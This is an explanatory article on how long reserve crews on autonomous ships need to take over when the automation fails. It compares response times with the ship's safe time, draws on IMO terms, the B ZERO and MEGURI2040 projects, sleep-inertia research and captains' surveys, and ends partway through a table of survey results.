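# Crew takeover time on autonomous ships and how to regulate it

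## Ships that navigate themselves with a crew in reserve

A maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, is a ship that can, to varying degrees, operate independently of human interaction. Many designs keep people in reserve, on board or in a control room ashore, who must take over when the automation fails. They need time to become fully capable of doing so, and until then the ship sails without adequate human control. Regulators have to decide how long that may last and what the ship must do in the meantime.

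The takeover window runs from the moment a ship's navigation system fails, which may be well before the alarm sounds, until a human is fully capable of controlling the ship. For example, software might be steering a cargo ship on the open sea at three in the morning, with the bridge empty and the officer responsible for navigation asleep in a cabin below. If the system fails and an alarm goes off in the cabin, the officer has to wake up, get to the bridge, and work out where the ship is and what the traffic around it is doing before giving orders. If all of that took ten minutes, a ship making 15 knots would cover two and a half nautical miles before anyone was properly in charge of it.

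### What a bridge watch does

On a conventional ship, an officer would already be on the bridge. The engine room can run unattended, but the bridge needs a person at all times. ABB's *B0* (2018), an equipment maker's proposal for a bridge that is sometimes empty, calls this person the officer of the watch, the deck officer responsible for watchkeeping and navigation.

*Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) bases the duties of a software watchkeeper on four steps in the human job: acquire information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. A human officer acquires information by looking out of the windows and checking the radar, the electronic chart and AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. Analysis mostly means judging which other ships will come too close, and when. The officer then chooses a course and speed that comply with COLREG, the 1972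 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, and steers accordingly.

Machines have long done much of that last step, with automatic heading and track control holding a ship on a planned line. Newer systems also do the other steps. NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) describes one that detects other ships through image recognition and radar analysis, calculates the collision risk, then plans and carries out an avoiding manoeuvre. Satoru Kuwahara, director of the Japanese consortium that developed it, explains that a coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally has six watchkeepers, working two at a time in three shifts, but would need only three if the system replaced one of each pair.

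People keep some responsibilities even when the bridge is empty. In Ugé and Hochgeschurz's design, humans decide during voyage planning which legs are fit for autonomous sailing, and the master can adjust many of the limits at which the software has to call for help.

### Four classes of ship

One useful way of sorting autonomous ships goes by where the people are:

1. Automation assists a crew that remains on watch.
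2. The bridge is periodically unattended, with the crew still on board.
3. The ship is uncrewed, and operators control or supervise it from a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which they can operate some or all of its functions.
4. The ship has no operators anywhere.

When automation only assists, the officer is at the controls and should already know the traffic situation. NYK decided to put its system on a car carrier under this arrangement, with the ship avoiding collisions automatically while the crew supervises and can switch to manual steering immediately. A ship with no operators also has no takeover problem, because nobody is there to take over, but its automation has to handle every situation it meets.

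Ships with a periodically unattended bridge and remotely supervised ships are the hard cases because they divide responsibility between a machine that is in control and a person who may soon have to take over. That person is in bed, doing other work or in another city. Rules for such ships need unambiguous criteria for when the automation may be in control and how control passes to a human. One approach compares the longest time the operator needs to respond with the shortest time for which the automation can still keep the ship safe.

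A ship can move between classes during a voyage, for example from an empty bridge in mid-ocean to a full watch in the harbour approach. It can also have reserves both on board and in a remote operations centre ashore. An operator who is awake at a screen may grasp the situation before the officer reaches the bridge, and the officer can still act if the link to shore fails. But somebody has to decide which of them is taking over, because the takeover window gets longer if each assumes that the other has control. Under the MASS Code, the non-mandatory safety code for autonomous cargo ships that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted in May 2026, the ship's documents should identify who or what performs each function in each mode of operation, who supervises it, and from where.

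### From normal operation to an unsafe state

The same Code defines terms for a ship's limits and for what happens when it crosses them. The operational envelope applies to the whole ship. IMO defines it as "the description of the MASS's operational capabilities and limitations", and it covers waters, weather, traffic, radio coverage and the division of tasks between people and machines. A traffic limit, for instance, might cap the number of other ships within six nautical miles. Inside this envelope are many operational design domains, each belonging to one system on board, such as the collision-avoidance software. The term means "the design range in which a system can operate as intended".

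If one of a ship's two radars fails and the design domain of its collision-avoidance software requires both, the software has left its design domain, but the ship may still be within its envelope. If the envelope allows the ship to continue in clear weather with one radar and its cameras, the ship is in a degraded state, meaning a deviation from normal operation or condition that could lead to a fallback state. The crew should still get an alert, because the ship has lost its redundancy.

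Then fog comes down and the cameras show nothing. With only one radar to rely on, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state, which older texts call a minimum risk condition. The ship might slow down, or stop and hold its position, until the officer has taken over. Designers may provide several fallback states for different failures.

If the fallback also fails, for example because the engine does not respond to the command to slow down, the ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state. This is an unsafe state, and only the contingency plan remains. The definition of an unsafe state also covers a system that exceeds its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident if nobody corrects it.

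It is unclear where the officer on the stairs fits in this sequence. The envelope includes the tasks assigned to people, so if a ship's documents assign radar failures to the officer, its owner could argue that the ship is only degraded, and still inside its envelope, while the officer is on the way up. A ship with identical equipment but differently worded documents would have to enter a fallback state as soon as the radar failed. The interval is better described as a transitory failure state, meaning a failure that should end soon because a human will take over or the system will recover, but the Code's list of definitions does not include that term. The drafting is also not entirely consistent. The chapter on system design equates operating "at a reduced performance level" with a fallback state, although under the Code a ship that does this inside its envelope is only degraded.

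### What sets off a takeover

B ZERO, a German research project on a bridge that can stay empty for up to eight hours, indicates when the officer would have to be called. Ugé and Hochgeschurz published a preliminary list of 15 factors, with limits for most of them. If some limits are crossed, the officer must take over the watch at once. For others, the officer only has to come to the bridge and evaluate the situation, and may then choose one of the manoeuvres that the software offers and leave the software in control.

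Many of these calls come with notice, because the system can predict that it will leave its limits. The route plan marks shallow water, areas under shore-based traffic services, dangerous areas and areas of expected bad weather as unfit for autonomous sailing, and the officer has to take the watch when the ship is 12 minutes away from one. The officer also comes up to evaluate if the ship has to give way to another and the two are due to pass within 1.5 nautical miles of each other in 12 minutes or less. Designers can lengthen these warnings if they prove too short, but the system would then call officers earlier and more often.

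Components can also fail suddenly, including radar, GPS, the gyro compass, the steering gear and the propulsion system, and the loss of any one of these requires an immediate takeover. Planning can't provide more warning, because the alarm sounds only after the component has failed. The officer then has only as long as the remaining equipment can keep the ship out of danger.

The worst case is an error that nothing on board detects, because no alarm sounds while the software misreads the situation and keeps steering. Ugé and Hochgeschurz state that the system can request help only if it constantly checks current conditions against its limits, and some of their limits are hard to check. The officer should come to the bridge when visibility falls to three nautical miles or less, but they concede that it is not yet clear how to measure visibility, so a ship could sail into fog without an alarm.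 Heavy traffic should also trigger a takeover, but they had not yet defined heavy traffic when they wrote.

Cross-checks between sensors help with part of this. B ZERO's list includes calling the officer when a target vanishes from the radar within 12 nautical miles and has no AIS data, which would catch some cases where the software has lost track of a real ship. IMO wants each autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is inside its design domain, and its sample alerts cover foreseen exits and equipment failures. It also recognises systemic failures, which arise from flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions between its parts, and not only from a broken component. Such a failure can occur without triggering an alarm. With nobody on the bridge to notice it, the takeover window then also includes the time until someone does.

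### B ZERO and the MEGURI2040 ships

Fraunhofer CML, a maritime logistics institute in Hamburg, coordinated the B ZERO project with partners including the shipowner Schulte Group and Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency. The German government contributed 2.7 million euros for December 2019 to November 2022. The partners fitted a test ship with cameras and near-field radars to supplement its existing radar and AIS, tried the system in real test runs, and presented the results in September 2023, according to Fraunhofer CML's *News 3.23* (2023).

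The project always meant to keep a crew on board. In Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement's *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO*, Lennart Swoboda, head of autonomy at the Schulte Group's shipowning arm, says the system is for the open sea, where there is less traffic. He says the crew most needs relief in dense traffic, which is a later goal.

The B ZERO partners set a standard that an unattended bridge must be as safe as a conventional one. To test this, *Quantitative risk assessment and risk control measure definition* (Yildiz, Burmeister and Constapel, 2025) compared attended and unattended bridges using fault trees and event trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident. It took its probabilities from published literature. Such a model is a reasonable way to find out which risks to work on first, but a record of real officers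 taking over from a real system would be much stronger evidence. B ZERO is a completed research project, and as of 2026 no ship is known to use its watch-free bridge in commercial service.

Japan has gone further. The Nippon Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in February 2020 in response to a shortage of seafarers. Its *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that all four ships in the programme's second stage had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels by 25 March 2026. All four were working regular commercial routes by August, according to an update that month (The Nippon Foundation, 2026).

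| Ship | Type | Gross tonnage | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry | 942 | Okayama to Shodoshima island | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | Container ship, newly built | 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with four stops | January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Ro-ro cargo ship (vehicles drive on and off) | 11,413 | Kushiro to Hitachi | By March 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship | 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

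The Nippon Foundation rates these ships as equivalent to "Level 4", a car-industry label for driving without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The label could be mistaken for the class of ships with no operators. *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) explains that the programme uses it for convenience while IMO discusses definitions for ships. The foundation also calls the operations "crewless", but Kuwahara told NYK that only the bridge is unmanned. Personnel remain on the vessel and can intervene when heavy traffic raises the risk of collision or the system becomes less stable. Two shore centres, one of them in a trailer that can move away from a disaster, can monitor several of the ships at once. MEGURI2040 is therefore a working example of the mixed arrangement, with people in reserve both on board and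 ashore.

It is unclear how often these bridges are empty. Kuwahara's staffing example still has one person on every watch. The operator of the *Olympia Dream Seto* plans to fully use the autonomous functions only once its crew knows the system better, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. An inspection certificate is therefore weak evidence about takeovers, since a ship can hold one and still sail most of its route with an officer keeping watch on the bridge. Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from the four ships as it prepares for full-fledged commercial navigation by around 2030.

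## Comparing the crew's response time with the ship's safe time

An officer asleep below is useful as a reserve only if the automation can keep the ship safe for longer than the officer needs to reach the bridge and understand the situation. In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (2021), Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl of the Norwegian institute SINTEF Ocean turned this into a condition that an approval authority could check. They thought response times would give a clearer criterion than levels of autonomy that grade how much of the decision-making a machine does.

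Their condition compares two times. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator could take to get to the controls, build up situational awareness and prepare to act. Situational awareness means perceiving what is around and inside the ship, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without human help. The operator can be away from the controls only while

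T_DL > T_MR

Both times depend on the situation, so a ship has one pair of values on an empty ocean at noon and another in a busy strait at night. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, illustrate this with an ordinary autopilot. If the officer knows that the way ahead will stay clear for long enough, the autopilot can steer alone. When there are obstacles nearby, the officer has to keep watching, even though the autopilot is doing the same job. If the owner then connects the autopilot to an anti-collision radar that raises the alarm early enough, the officer can leave again. They conclude that autonomy doesn't come in levels, because an operator either can or can't trust the automation to manage alone under the current conditions.

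They rightly claim only that the inequality is a necessary criterion, because an officer who arrives in time can still give the wrong order.

### Degrees of automation and of human control

Rødseth and colleagues used the two times to define four degrees of automation and four of human control.

| Degree | Automation | Response deadline | Human control | Maximum response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
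| 0 | Low | T_DL = 0 | None | T_MR = ∞ |
| 1 | Partial | T_DL > 0, but the system cannot calculate it | Available | T_MR > about 20 minutes |
| 2 | Constrained | T_DL > t, and the system can calculate it | Discontinuous | T_MR > about 1 minute |
| 3 | Full | T_DL = ∞ | Continuous | T_MR about 0 |

The two scales are separate, so a ship's degrees of automation and human control can come from different rows, and both can change during a voyage. A ship with an empty bridge on a fine night might have automation of degree 2 and human control of degree 1, then switch to automation of degree 0 and human control of degree 3 in port.

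Combining the scales gives four ways of running a ship. In full autonomy, nobody is at the controls and the automation handles every expected event. In autonomous control, the operator is away, but the alarm will come early enough for a safe return. An operator-assisted ship needs someone near the controls, who judges how long it is safe to step away, and an operator-exclusive ship needs someone at the controls all the time. Periodically unattended bridges depend on autonomous control, and so do remote operators who look after several ships at once.

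The step from partial to constrained automation matters most for crewing. Partial automation may cope for an hour or for two minutes, and because neither the software nor the officer can predict which, the officer has to stay close. Rødseth made this point in a 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, and argued that partial autonomy generally saves no more crew than much simpler automation. An owner who wants the officer to be able to sleep needs software with known limits, even if those limits are narrow.

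The 20 minutes is for a crew that is asleep and has to muster at the controls, and the one minute is for a crew that is awake but busy with something else. Rødseth and colleagues call both figures rough indications. A year earlier, Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, allowed less than 10 minutes for an operator who is elsewhere and possibly asleep, and less than two for one who is at the control position but doing other work. They based these figures on experience from conventional shipping and expected research to change them. Estimates from the same institute therefore differ by a factor of two on the figure that determines whether the crew may sleep.

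A third figure comes from *Who will be first* (Rødseth, 2022), a talk comparing cars with ships, which lists a "crew reaction time" of two seconds for cars and 12 minutes for ships. These look more like deadlines than reaction times, because they closely match the time each vehicle takes to cover its obstacle detection range. A ship travelling at the listed 30 km/h covers its 6,000-metre range in exactly 12 minutes, and a car travelling at 100 km/h covers its 50-metre range in 1.8 seconds. On that reading, 12 minutes is how long a crew has before its ship reaches a stationary object, whether or not the crew can respond that fast. If the object is another ship approaching at the same speed, the crew has six minutes.

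### From automatic navigation to a fallback state

Rødseth and colleagues also describe a simple controller that applies the deadline. Their example is a ship with an operator in a remote operations centre, and the controller has four states:

1. Idle. The controller waits for the operator to hand over control.
2. Automatic navigation. The controller is in charge. If traffic becomes too dense, it sends the operator a request to intervene.
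3. Transfer of control. The controller keeps steering while it waits for the operator to take over.
4. Minimum risk condition. If T_DL expires before the operator has taken over, the controller puts the ship into a predefined condition, such as stopping and holding position, until somebody does.

The third state is the transitory failure state described in the previous section, in which the officer is still on the stairs. Rødseth and Wennersberg treat a handover between automation and operator as a designed feature of the ship, inside its operational envelope. If the officer is late, the ship leaves the envelope only when T_DL runs out. This boundary is more useful than one that depends on how the owner has worded the ship's documents, provided that somebody has calculated T_DL honestly.

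They also object to "minimum risk condition", the older name for a fallback state. A ship stopped in a shipping lane may be at tolerable risk, but that risk is not necessarily minimal.

### Working out the deadline

Navigation is only one of the functions that have to keep going. A ship also has to generate power, stay stable and detect fire and flooding, and each function has its own deadline in a given situation. Rødseth and colleagues set the deadline for the whole ship at the smallest of these:

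T_DL = min (T_DL of navigation, T_DL of power, T_DL of stability, …)

Suppose the software could navigate for another 30 minutes, but the only working generator will overheat in eight. The ship's safe time is then eight minutes. Averaging the times for the different functions would overstate it.

Response times can also differ between functions, which a single T_MR for the ship does not show. Fjørtoft and Rødseth ask what kind of expertise a handover requires, such as navigation or engineering. A navigator who reaches the bridge in five minutes may not be able to help with the generator. If T_DL is eight minutes and the engineer needs 12, the ship fails the test even though the navigator arrives in time. Designers should either compare the two times for each function or compare the smallest T_DL with the T_MR of the slowest person the ship might need.

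For a single function, Fjørtoft and Rødseth get T_DL from a map of the states a ship can pass through on its way to a fallback. They add the shortest times along each path and take the smallest total. Their example is a ship following a planned track, with a full stop as the fallback. The three states depend on visibility and on how closely and how soon another vessel will pass. They give no durations, so the following numbers are invented.

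Suppose the officer is asleep and T_MR is 10 minutes. The radar detects a distant ship on a converging course. At least nine minutes will pass before the encounter counts as close, four more before it becomes a conflict that the software can't resolve, and another two before the ship has to stop. T_DL is therefore 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 minutes. The officer may sleep, and if the alarm sounds at first detection, there will be five minutes to spare.

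Later the ship nears a fishing ground, where small boats may not show up on radar until they are close. An encounter there can skip the first nine minutes, so T_DL drops to six minutes. If the officer is still in bed when a boat appears, the software can keep control for six minutes and must then stop the ship, which stays in a fallback state for four minutes until the officer is ready. To avoid that, the ship must call the officer at least 10 minutes before it reaches the fishing ground, while the longer deadline still applies.

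Keeping the officer awake would also help. An officer doing paperwork, with a T_MR of two minutes, could continue working while the ship is on the fishing ground. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) proposes a similar approach for control rooms. Porathe argues that whether an operator needs six seconds or six minutes to get back into the loop depends on how complicated the situation is and how far out of the loop the operator has drifted. He suggests scheduling operators at different readiness levels and giving the automation the current level, so that it can adjust how early it calls.

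Designers cannot calculate a deadline for some states, because the software may or may not find a solution. Fjørtoft and Rødseth say designers can either limit how long the software tries before it alerts the operator or assign these states to the operator from the start. Either choice means the ship will alert the operator in some situations the software would have resolved alone, but unless designers make one of these choices, there is no T_DL to compare with the crew's response time.

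### Distance covered before anyone is ready

How far a ship travels before the crew takes over depends on its speed, and *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues) uses 18 knots as a representative figure. Captains surveyed for the paper estimated that they need 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, and the longest estimate was 10 minutes. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on inland vessels suggesting that people already at the controls need more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios.

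| Response time | Basis | Distance at 18 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Inland vessel experiment | 185 metres |
| 1 minute | Crew awake but busy (Rødseth and colleagues) | 0.3 nautical miles |
| 2.9 minutes | Captains' average estimate (Wróbel and colleagues) | 0.87 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | Captains' longest estimate (Wróbel and colleagues) | 3 nautical miles |
| 20 minutes | Crew asleep (Rødseth and colleagues) | 6 nautical miles |

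These distances assume one ship holding its speed. Two ships meeting head-on at 18 knots each close the gap twice as fast, so they are 12 nautical miles apart 20 minutes before they meet. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. The radar would have to detect the other ship at more than 12 miles, because the officer also needs time to turn after working out what to do.

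### Why the response time has to be a maximum

The captains' average of 2.9 minutes is too short to use as T_MR in the inequality, even though a shorter T_MR lets the officer sleep in more places. If a designer used the average and accepted a T_DL of four minutes, the captain who needs 10 minutes would be six minutes late, during which the ship would cover another 1.8 nautical miles at 18 knots. A fast response on one night does not make up for a slow one on another, so the ship can regularly run out of time even when the average response is shorter than T_DL.

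T_DL is a minimum for the same reason. The condition has to hold even when the slowest response coincides with the shortest deadline. This may well happen, since an officer probably needs longest to understand the crowded scenes that leave the least time.

The true maximum response time is hard to establish. No survey will find the slowest officer at sea, and an officer who sleeps through the alarm has no maximum. In practice, somebody has to choose a limit that officers nearly always meet and rely on a fallback for when they don't. Fjørtoft and Rødseth count an operator's failure to respond among the reasons for entering a fallback. The limit costs money whether it is set high or low. A high T_MR means more calls and more broken sleep, so owners will have a reason to argue for a low one.

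### Forecasts, sudden failures and unnoticed errors

The condition works best when the automation can predict when it will reach its limits. In *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, a study from the B ZERO project, Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz distinguish between expected and unexpected exits from the design domain. The officer can be up and dressed in time for an expected exit, such as shallow water marked in the voyage plan. The timing of an unexpected exit, such as a complicated traffic situation, can't be known long in advance, but the system may still predict it some minutes ahead.

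Those limits seem reasonable for an officer who is awake, but too short for one who is in bed. B ZERO gives 12 minutes' notice of a close pass when its own ship has to give way, and Ugé and Hochgeschurz set 15 minutes for when the other ship does. Both are shorter than the 20 minutes that Rødseth and colleagues allow for a sleeping crew. With a T_MR of 10 minutes, the 12-minute call leaves two minutes to choose and carry out a manoeuvre, and a large ship should have begun turning well before those last two minutes.

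Other ships also make the forecast less reliable. Rødseth and colleagues point out that a control system can model coastlines and weather, but generally cannot know what the person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. If a T_DL of 15 minutes depends on all other ships holding course, it is an estimate of the likely time, whereas T_DL is defined as the shortest time.

The condition is harder to meet when a failure is sudden. If the ship loses its steering gear and has no backup, the automation can't keep it on a safe course, so T_DL is zero and the inequality fails for every officer who isn't already at the controls. Rødseth's 2018 version of the condition covers every state the ship could enter next that needs a human. Each must stay safe, with nobody acting, for longer than the operator's allotted time. Read strictly, this means a ship that could lose its only means of steering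 at any moment should never have an empty bridge near land. In mid-ocean, the same ship might drift for hours without hitting anything, which would leave plenty of time for an officer to respond.

When a failure would leave the crew no time to respond, designers can fit a second system that takes over at once and gives the crew some time. Otherwise they have to rely on a fallback still working after the failure, and some failures disable it too.

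The cruise ship *Viking Sky* came close to disaster this way on 23 March 2019, with a crew on duty. Porathe reconstructs the events from an interim accident report and other accounts. In a storm off the Norwegian coast, automatic protection shut down the diesel generators because their lubricating oil was low, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion with 1,373 people on board. It dropped both anchors but kept drifting. The engine crew needed about half an hour to get generators running again, and at the worst point the ship was about ten minutes from grounding. The navigation was working, but the power supply reached its limit first and so set the ship's deadline. T_MR covers only the time until the crew is ready to act, so it leaves out the time they then needed to restore power.

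That blackout had warning signs. Eighteen low-oil alarms sounded that morning, each clearing within seconds, and another came at 13:37, 21 minutes before the ship lost power. A system that had predicted the blackout from those alarms could have woken an officer early enough for even a fairly slow response. Better diagnosis can make some seemingly sudden failures predictable, but not those in which a part breaks without warning.

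Neither T_MR nor T_DL includes the time before an error is detected. T_MR begins with an alert, and Fjørtoft and Rødseth count T_DL from the moment the automation detects a potential problem. Suppose a position error puts the ship on course to run aground in 15 minutes, and the software takes nine minutes to detect it. The officer needs 10 minutes and is ready at minute 19, four minutes after the grounding. The ship would still pass a test that compared the full 15 minutes with the officer's 10.

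Adding the detection delay to T_MR would correct the calculation, but nobody can put an upper limit on how long it takes to detect an error they haven't anticipated. Machine learning makes this harder. Rødseth warned in 2018 that designers can't define in advance the limits of what a deep-learning function can do, and suggested restricting its use with simpler limits, such as the weather or the number and distance of other ships. That would keep the software out of conditions where mistakes are likely, but it could still misread an object on a clear day with one other ship in sight.

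Christensen and colleagues are working on part of the gap. They note that a conventional system may track a vessel correctly without detecting that it is on fire, or detect a boat but miss the flag that means divers are in the water. Their design includes a fast camera monitor that triggers an alert when a scene is unlike those the ship has encountered before, even if the ordinary sensors would not. They have tested the monitor on only a small number of maritime scenes. Because it responds only to scenes that look unusual, it could still miss a wrong position on an ordinary stretch of sea.

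## Takeover by the crew on board

When the officer is below deck, a takeover begins when the system detects a fault and sounds an alert. The officer wakes up or drops another task, gets to the bridge, adjusts to the dark and builds situational awareness. The officer then decides what to do and gives an order, and the ship takes some time to respond.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the whole sequence, at sea or in a simulator, with officers called from rest to an unattended bridge. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN may produce some in its *Alert* project, which it planned to start in March or April 2026 and run for three years. MARIN will consider how long watchkeepers need to "regain cognition", test alerts in simulators and collect feedback from crews on working ships. For now, the evidence comes from captains' memories, sleep laboratories, drivers of automated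 cars, and simulator experiments with navigators who were already awake and at the controls.

### Detecting the fault and sounding the alert

Some faults are obvious at once, such as a radar that stops sending data. Others come and go, like the low-oil alarms on the *Viking Sky* that each cleared within seconds. A designer can make the system wake someone only if a fault persists, which avoids some false alarms but delays every real one.

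False alarms may lead people to stop responding. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars, warns that drivers can mistake even a genuine request for a false alarm if it comes very early. A ship's officer who has climbed to the bridge several times for nothing might likewise be slower to get up the next time.

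The fault can also disable the alarm. Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) modelled this for B ZERO in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*. They estimated that a collision involving a blackout was about three times as likely with an unattended bridge as with an attended one, because the blackout shuts down B ZERO and the crew isn't warned in time about a ship on a collision course. For a loss of propulsion, when the system can still alert the crew, they estimated that the unattended bridge was about three times safer. An alarm with its own power supply should therefore reduce the extra risk in a blackout.

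In the same model, the handover from B ZERO to a human was the most likely failure, with a 4.8% chance of failing. It was also the part of B ZERO that most affected the risk of collision. Yildiz and colleagues did not observe this rate in real takeovers, but the results suggest that improving the handover would make more difference than improving most of the sensors.

### Waking up

An alarm has to wake the officer and get them out of bed. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments*, a review of how sounds affect waking, quotes a firefighter who pressed the button on a pager during an emergency and "went straight back to sleep again". A ship's system therefore can't treat a silenced alarm as proof that somebody is coming.

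An officer who does get up will probably experience sleep inertia, a temporary drop in alertness and performance after waking. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), it impairs decision-making, problem-solving, reaction time and balance, and is worst immediately after waking. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* gives 15 to 30 minutes as the typical time for it to clear, although some studies found that performance took two hours to stabilise, even after a full night's sleep.

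The first few minutes after waking are the most worrying for a ship, because that is when the officer arrives on the bridge. Bruck and Pisani's *Effects of sleep inertia on decision making performance* describes an experiment in which people were woken abruptly at night. In the first three minutes, they made decisions at only 51% of their best level if they had been in deep sleep, and at 65% if they had been in REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams. Captains say they need about three minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. The experiment may overstate the problem at sea, since a loud alarm, fear and climbing several flights of stairs might all wake an officer faster. For this reason, Bruck and Pisani called for research on continuous noise, emotional arousal and physical activity.

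*Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites a more realistic test, in which junior officers woken early in the morning for a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than a group tested during the day. The time of day could explain part of the difference. In the paper's own experiment, waking people at night did not strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number given. Grogginess may therefore affect some kinds of judgement much more than others.

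How well the officer has slept also matters. Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, tested 42 people after nine hours in bed, and again after a three-hour sleep following a night without sleep. After the short sleep, the control group reacted 39 milliseconds more slowly at five minutes after waking, and 49 milliseconds more slowly at 15 minutes, than at 55 minutes. Performance levelled off after about 35 minutes. After nine hours in bed, the control group showed no clear slowdown at five or 15 minutes, though a group given a memory exercise on waking did.

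A delay of 49 milliseconds makes no difference to a ship. Lapses of attention are more relevant, and after the short sleep the control group had about two more at five minutes than at 55. But the test only required people to respond when something appeared on a screen, which is much easier than judging the courses of several ships. The participants also woke at seven in the morning, while Kovac and colleagues report that grogginess tends to be worst when people who normally sleep from eleven to seven are woken between about three and five. It is also worse when people wake from deep sleep or have already lost sleep.

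Ships' officers often sleep badly. *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions* describes long, irregular hours and sleep that is likely to be interrupted by noise and the ship's motion. An owner would probably want to leave the bridge empty mainly at night, so many calls would come when officers are least able to handle them. However, MARIN hopes that unattended periods will reduce fatigue, because they helped engineers keep more regular sleeping hours. An officer who sleeps through most nights might handle an occasional call better than today's watchkeepers.

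Grogginess has contributed to serious mistakes in other jobs. Kovac and colleagues cite an air crash that killed 158 people. The captain had taken control after a nap in the cockpit. Firefighters blamed grogginess for navigation errors that delayed their arrival, and ambulance staff blamed it for sending the wrong team to an incident.

Sleep inertia has no quick, well-tested cure. Beauchamps and colleagues found that five minutes of breathing exercises, stretching and squats shortened reaction times by 49 milliseconds compared with the control group. The evidence is promising but weak, because each group had only 14 people and all of them knew which treatment they were getting. The routine also takes five minutes, although the climb to the bridge might provide some of the same exercise. *Duration of sleep inertia*, a document from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), lists short naps,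 light and caffeine as the most promising measures, but notes that no study had tested any of them in an aircraft. Short naps defeat the purpose of giving the officer a night's sleep, and drinking coffee before bed makes little sense for someone who may not get a call. Light remains an option, but on a dark bridge it could impair the officer's night vision.

The simplest remedy for grogginess after waking is to wait. The Sleep Research Society's *Fighting grogginess after sleep* (2023) recommends at least 20 minutes between waking and any important decision or safety-critical task, including driving a car. Kovac and colleagues suggest 30 minutes, but acknowledge that emergencies don't always allow it. Their alternatives include staggering sleep so that one person is always awake to do the critical tasks. Where this isn't possible, they suggest preparing before going to sleep, using checklists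 and having a second person check critical actions.

This evidence supports SINTEF Ocean's longer estimate for a sleeping crew, about 20 minutes, over its shorter one of less than 10. An officer could reach the bridge in three minutes and still be unfit to make a difficult decision for another 15. The takeover window should include those 15 minutes, because it ends only when a human is fully capable of controlling the ship.

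### Reaching the bridge and seeing in the dark

An officer who is already awake avoids the grogginess but may take longer to reach the bridge. An officer inspecting cargo on deck can be further away than one asleep in a cabin one floor below the bridge, and may have to make the job safe before leaving it. Heavy rolling slows everyone on the stairs.

At night the bridge is kept dark so that watchkeepers can see outside. After bright light, eyes take several minutes to adapt enough to be useful and around half an hour to reach full sensitivity. No takeover study appears to have measured how much this delays an officer called to an unattended bridge. Beauchamps and colleagues woke their participants to room lighting of 500 lux, about as bright as an office. An officer who woke to the same light in a cabin might feel more awake on reaching the bridge but be less able to see a small unlit boat.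 Radar can help while the officer's eyes adapt, but small boats don't always show up on it.

The handover procedure also takes time. In the process Hochgeschurz and colleagues propose for planned takeovers, the officer first checks an overview of the system's status. If the software is carrying out a manoeuvre, the handover has to wait. Otherwise the officer logs in to confirm their identity, deals with checklists, the master's orders and the logbook, and studies the traffic. These steps are reasonable when shallow water is half an hour ahead, but an officer facing an imminent collision shouldn't have to do paperwork first. Hochgeschurz and colleagues drew up a separate process for unexpected takeovers.

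They also wanted the system to make sure that the officer was fit to take over, but had not decided how. On a conventional ship, the officer going off watch judges this in person and can refuse to hand over to somebody who is clearly half asleep or ill, but on an empty bridge there is nobody to do this.

### What captains remember about emergency calls

For unexpected calls, Hochgeschurz and colleagues started from how watch officers already call the captain for help. Wróbel and colleagues used the same comparison in their survey. To a captain in a cabin, an ordinary ship is somewhat autonomous, since it sails without the captain's involvement until a junior officer calls.

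Forty-seven master mariners, people licensed to captain ships, answered an online questionnaire. Of these, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each on average. The mariners' estimates for a routine call averaged 6.1 minutes, and the longest was 30 minutes. For an emergency, the average was 2.9 minutes and the longest was 10 minutes. Nine mariners estimated five minutes for an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles.

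Wróbel and colleagues also asked about two actual calls, the most recent emergency and the most stressful one.

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach the bridge, understand the situation and take over | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Average time available | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Handover by the watch officer | Effective in 32 cases, partly effective in 5 | Effective in 27 of 37 cases, partly effective in 9, ineffective in 1 |
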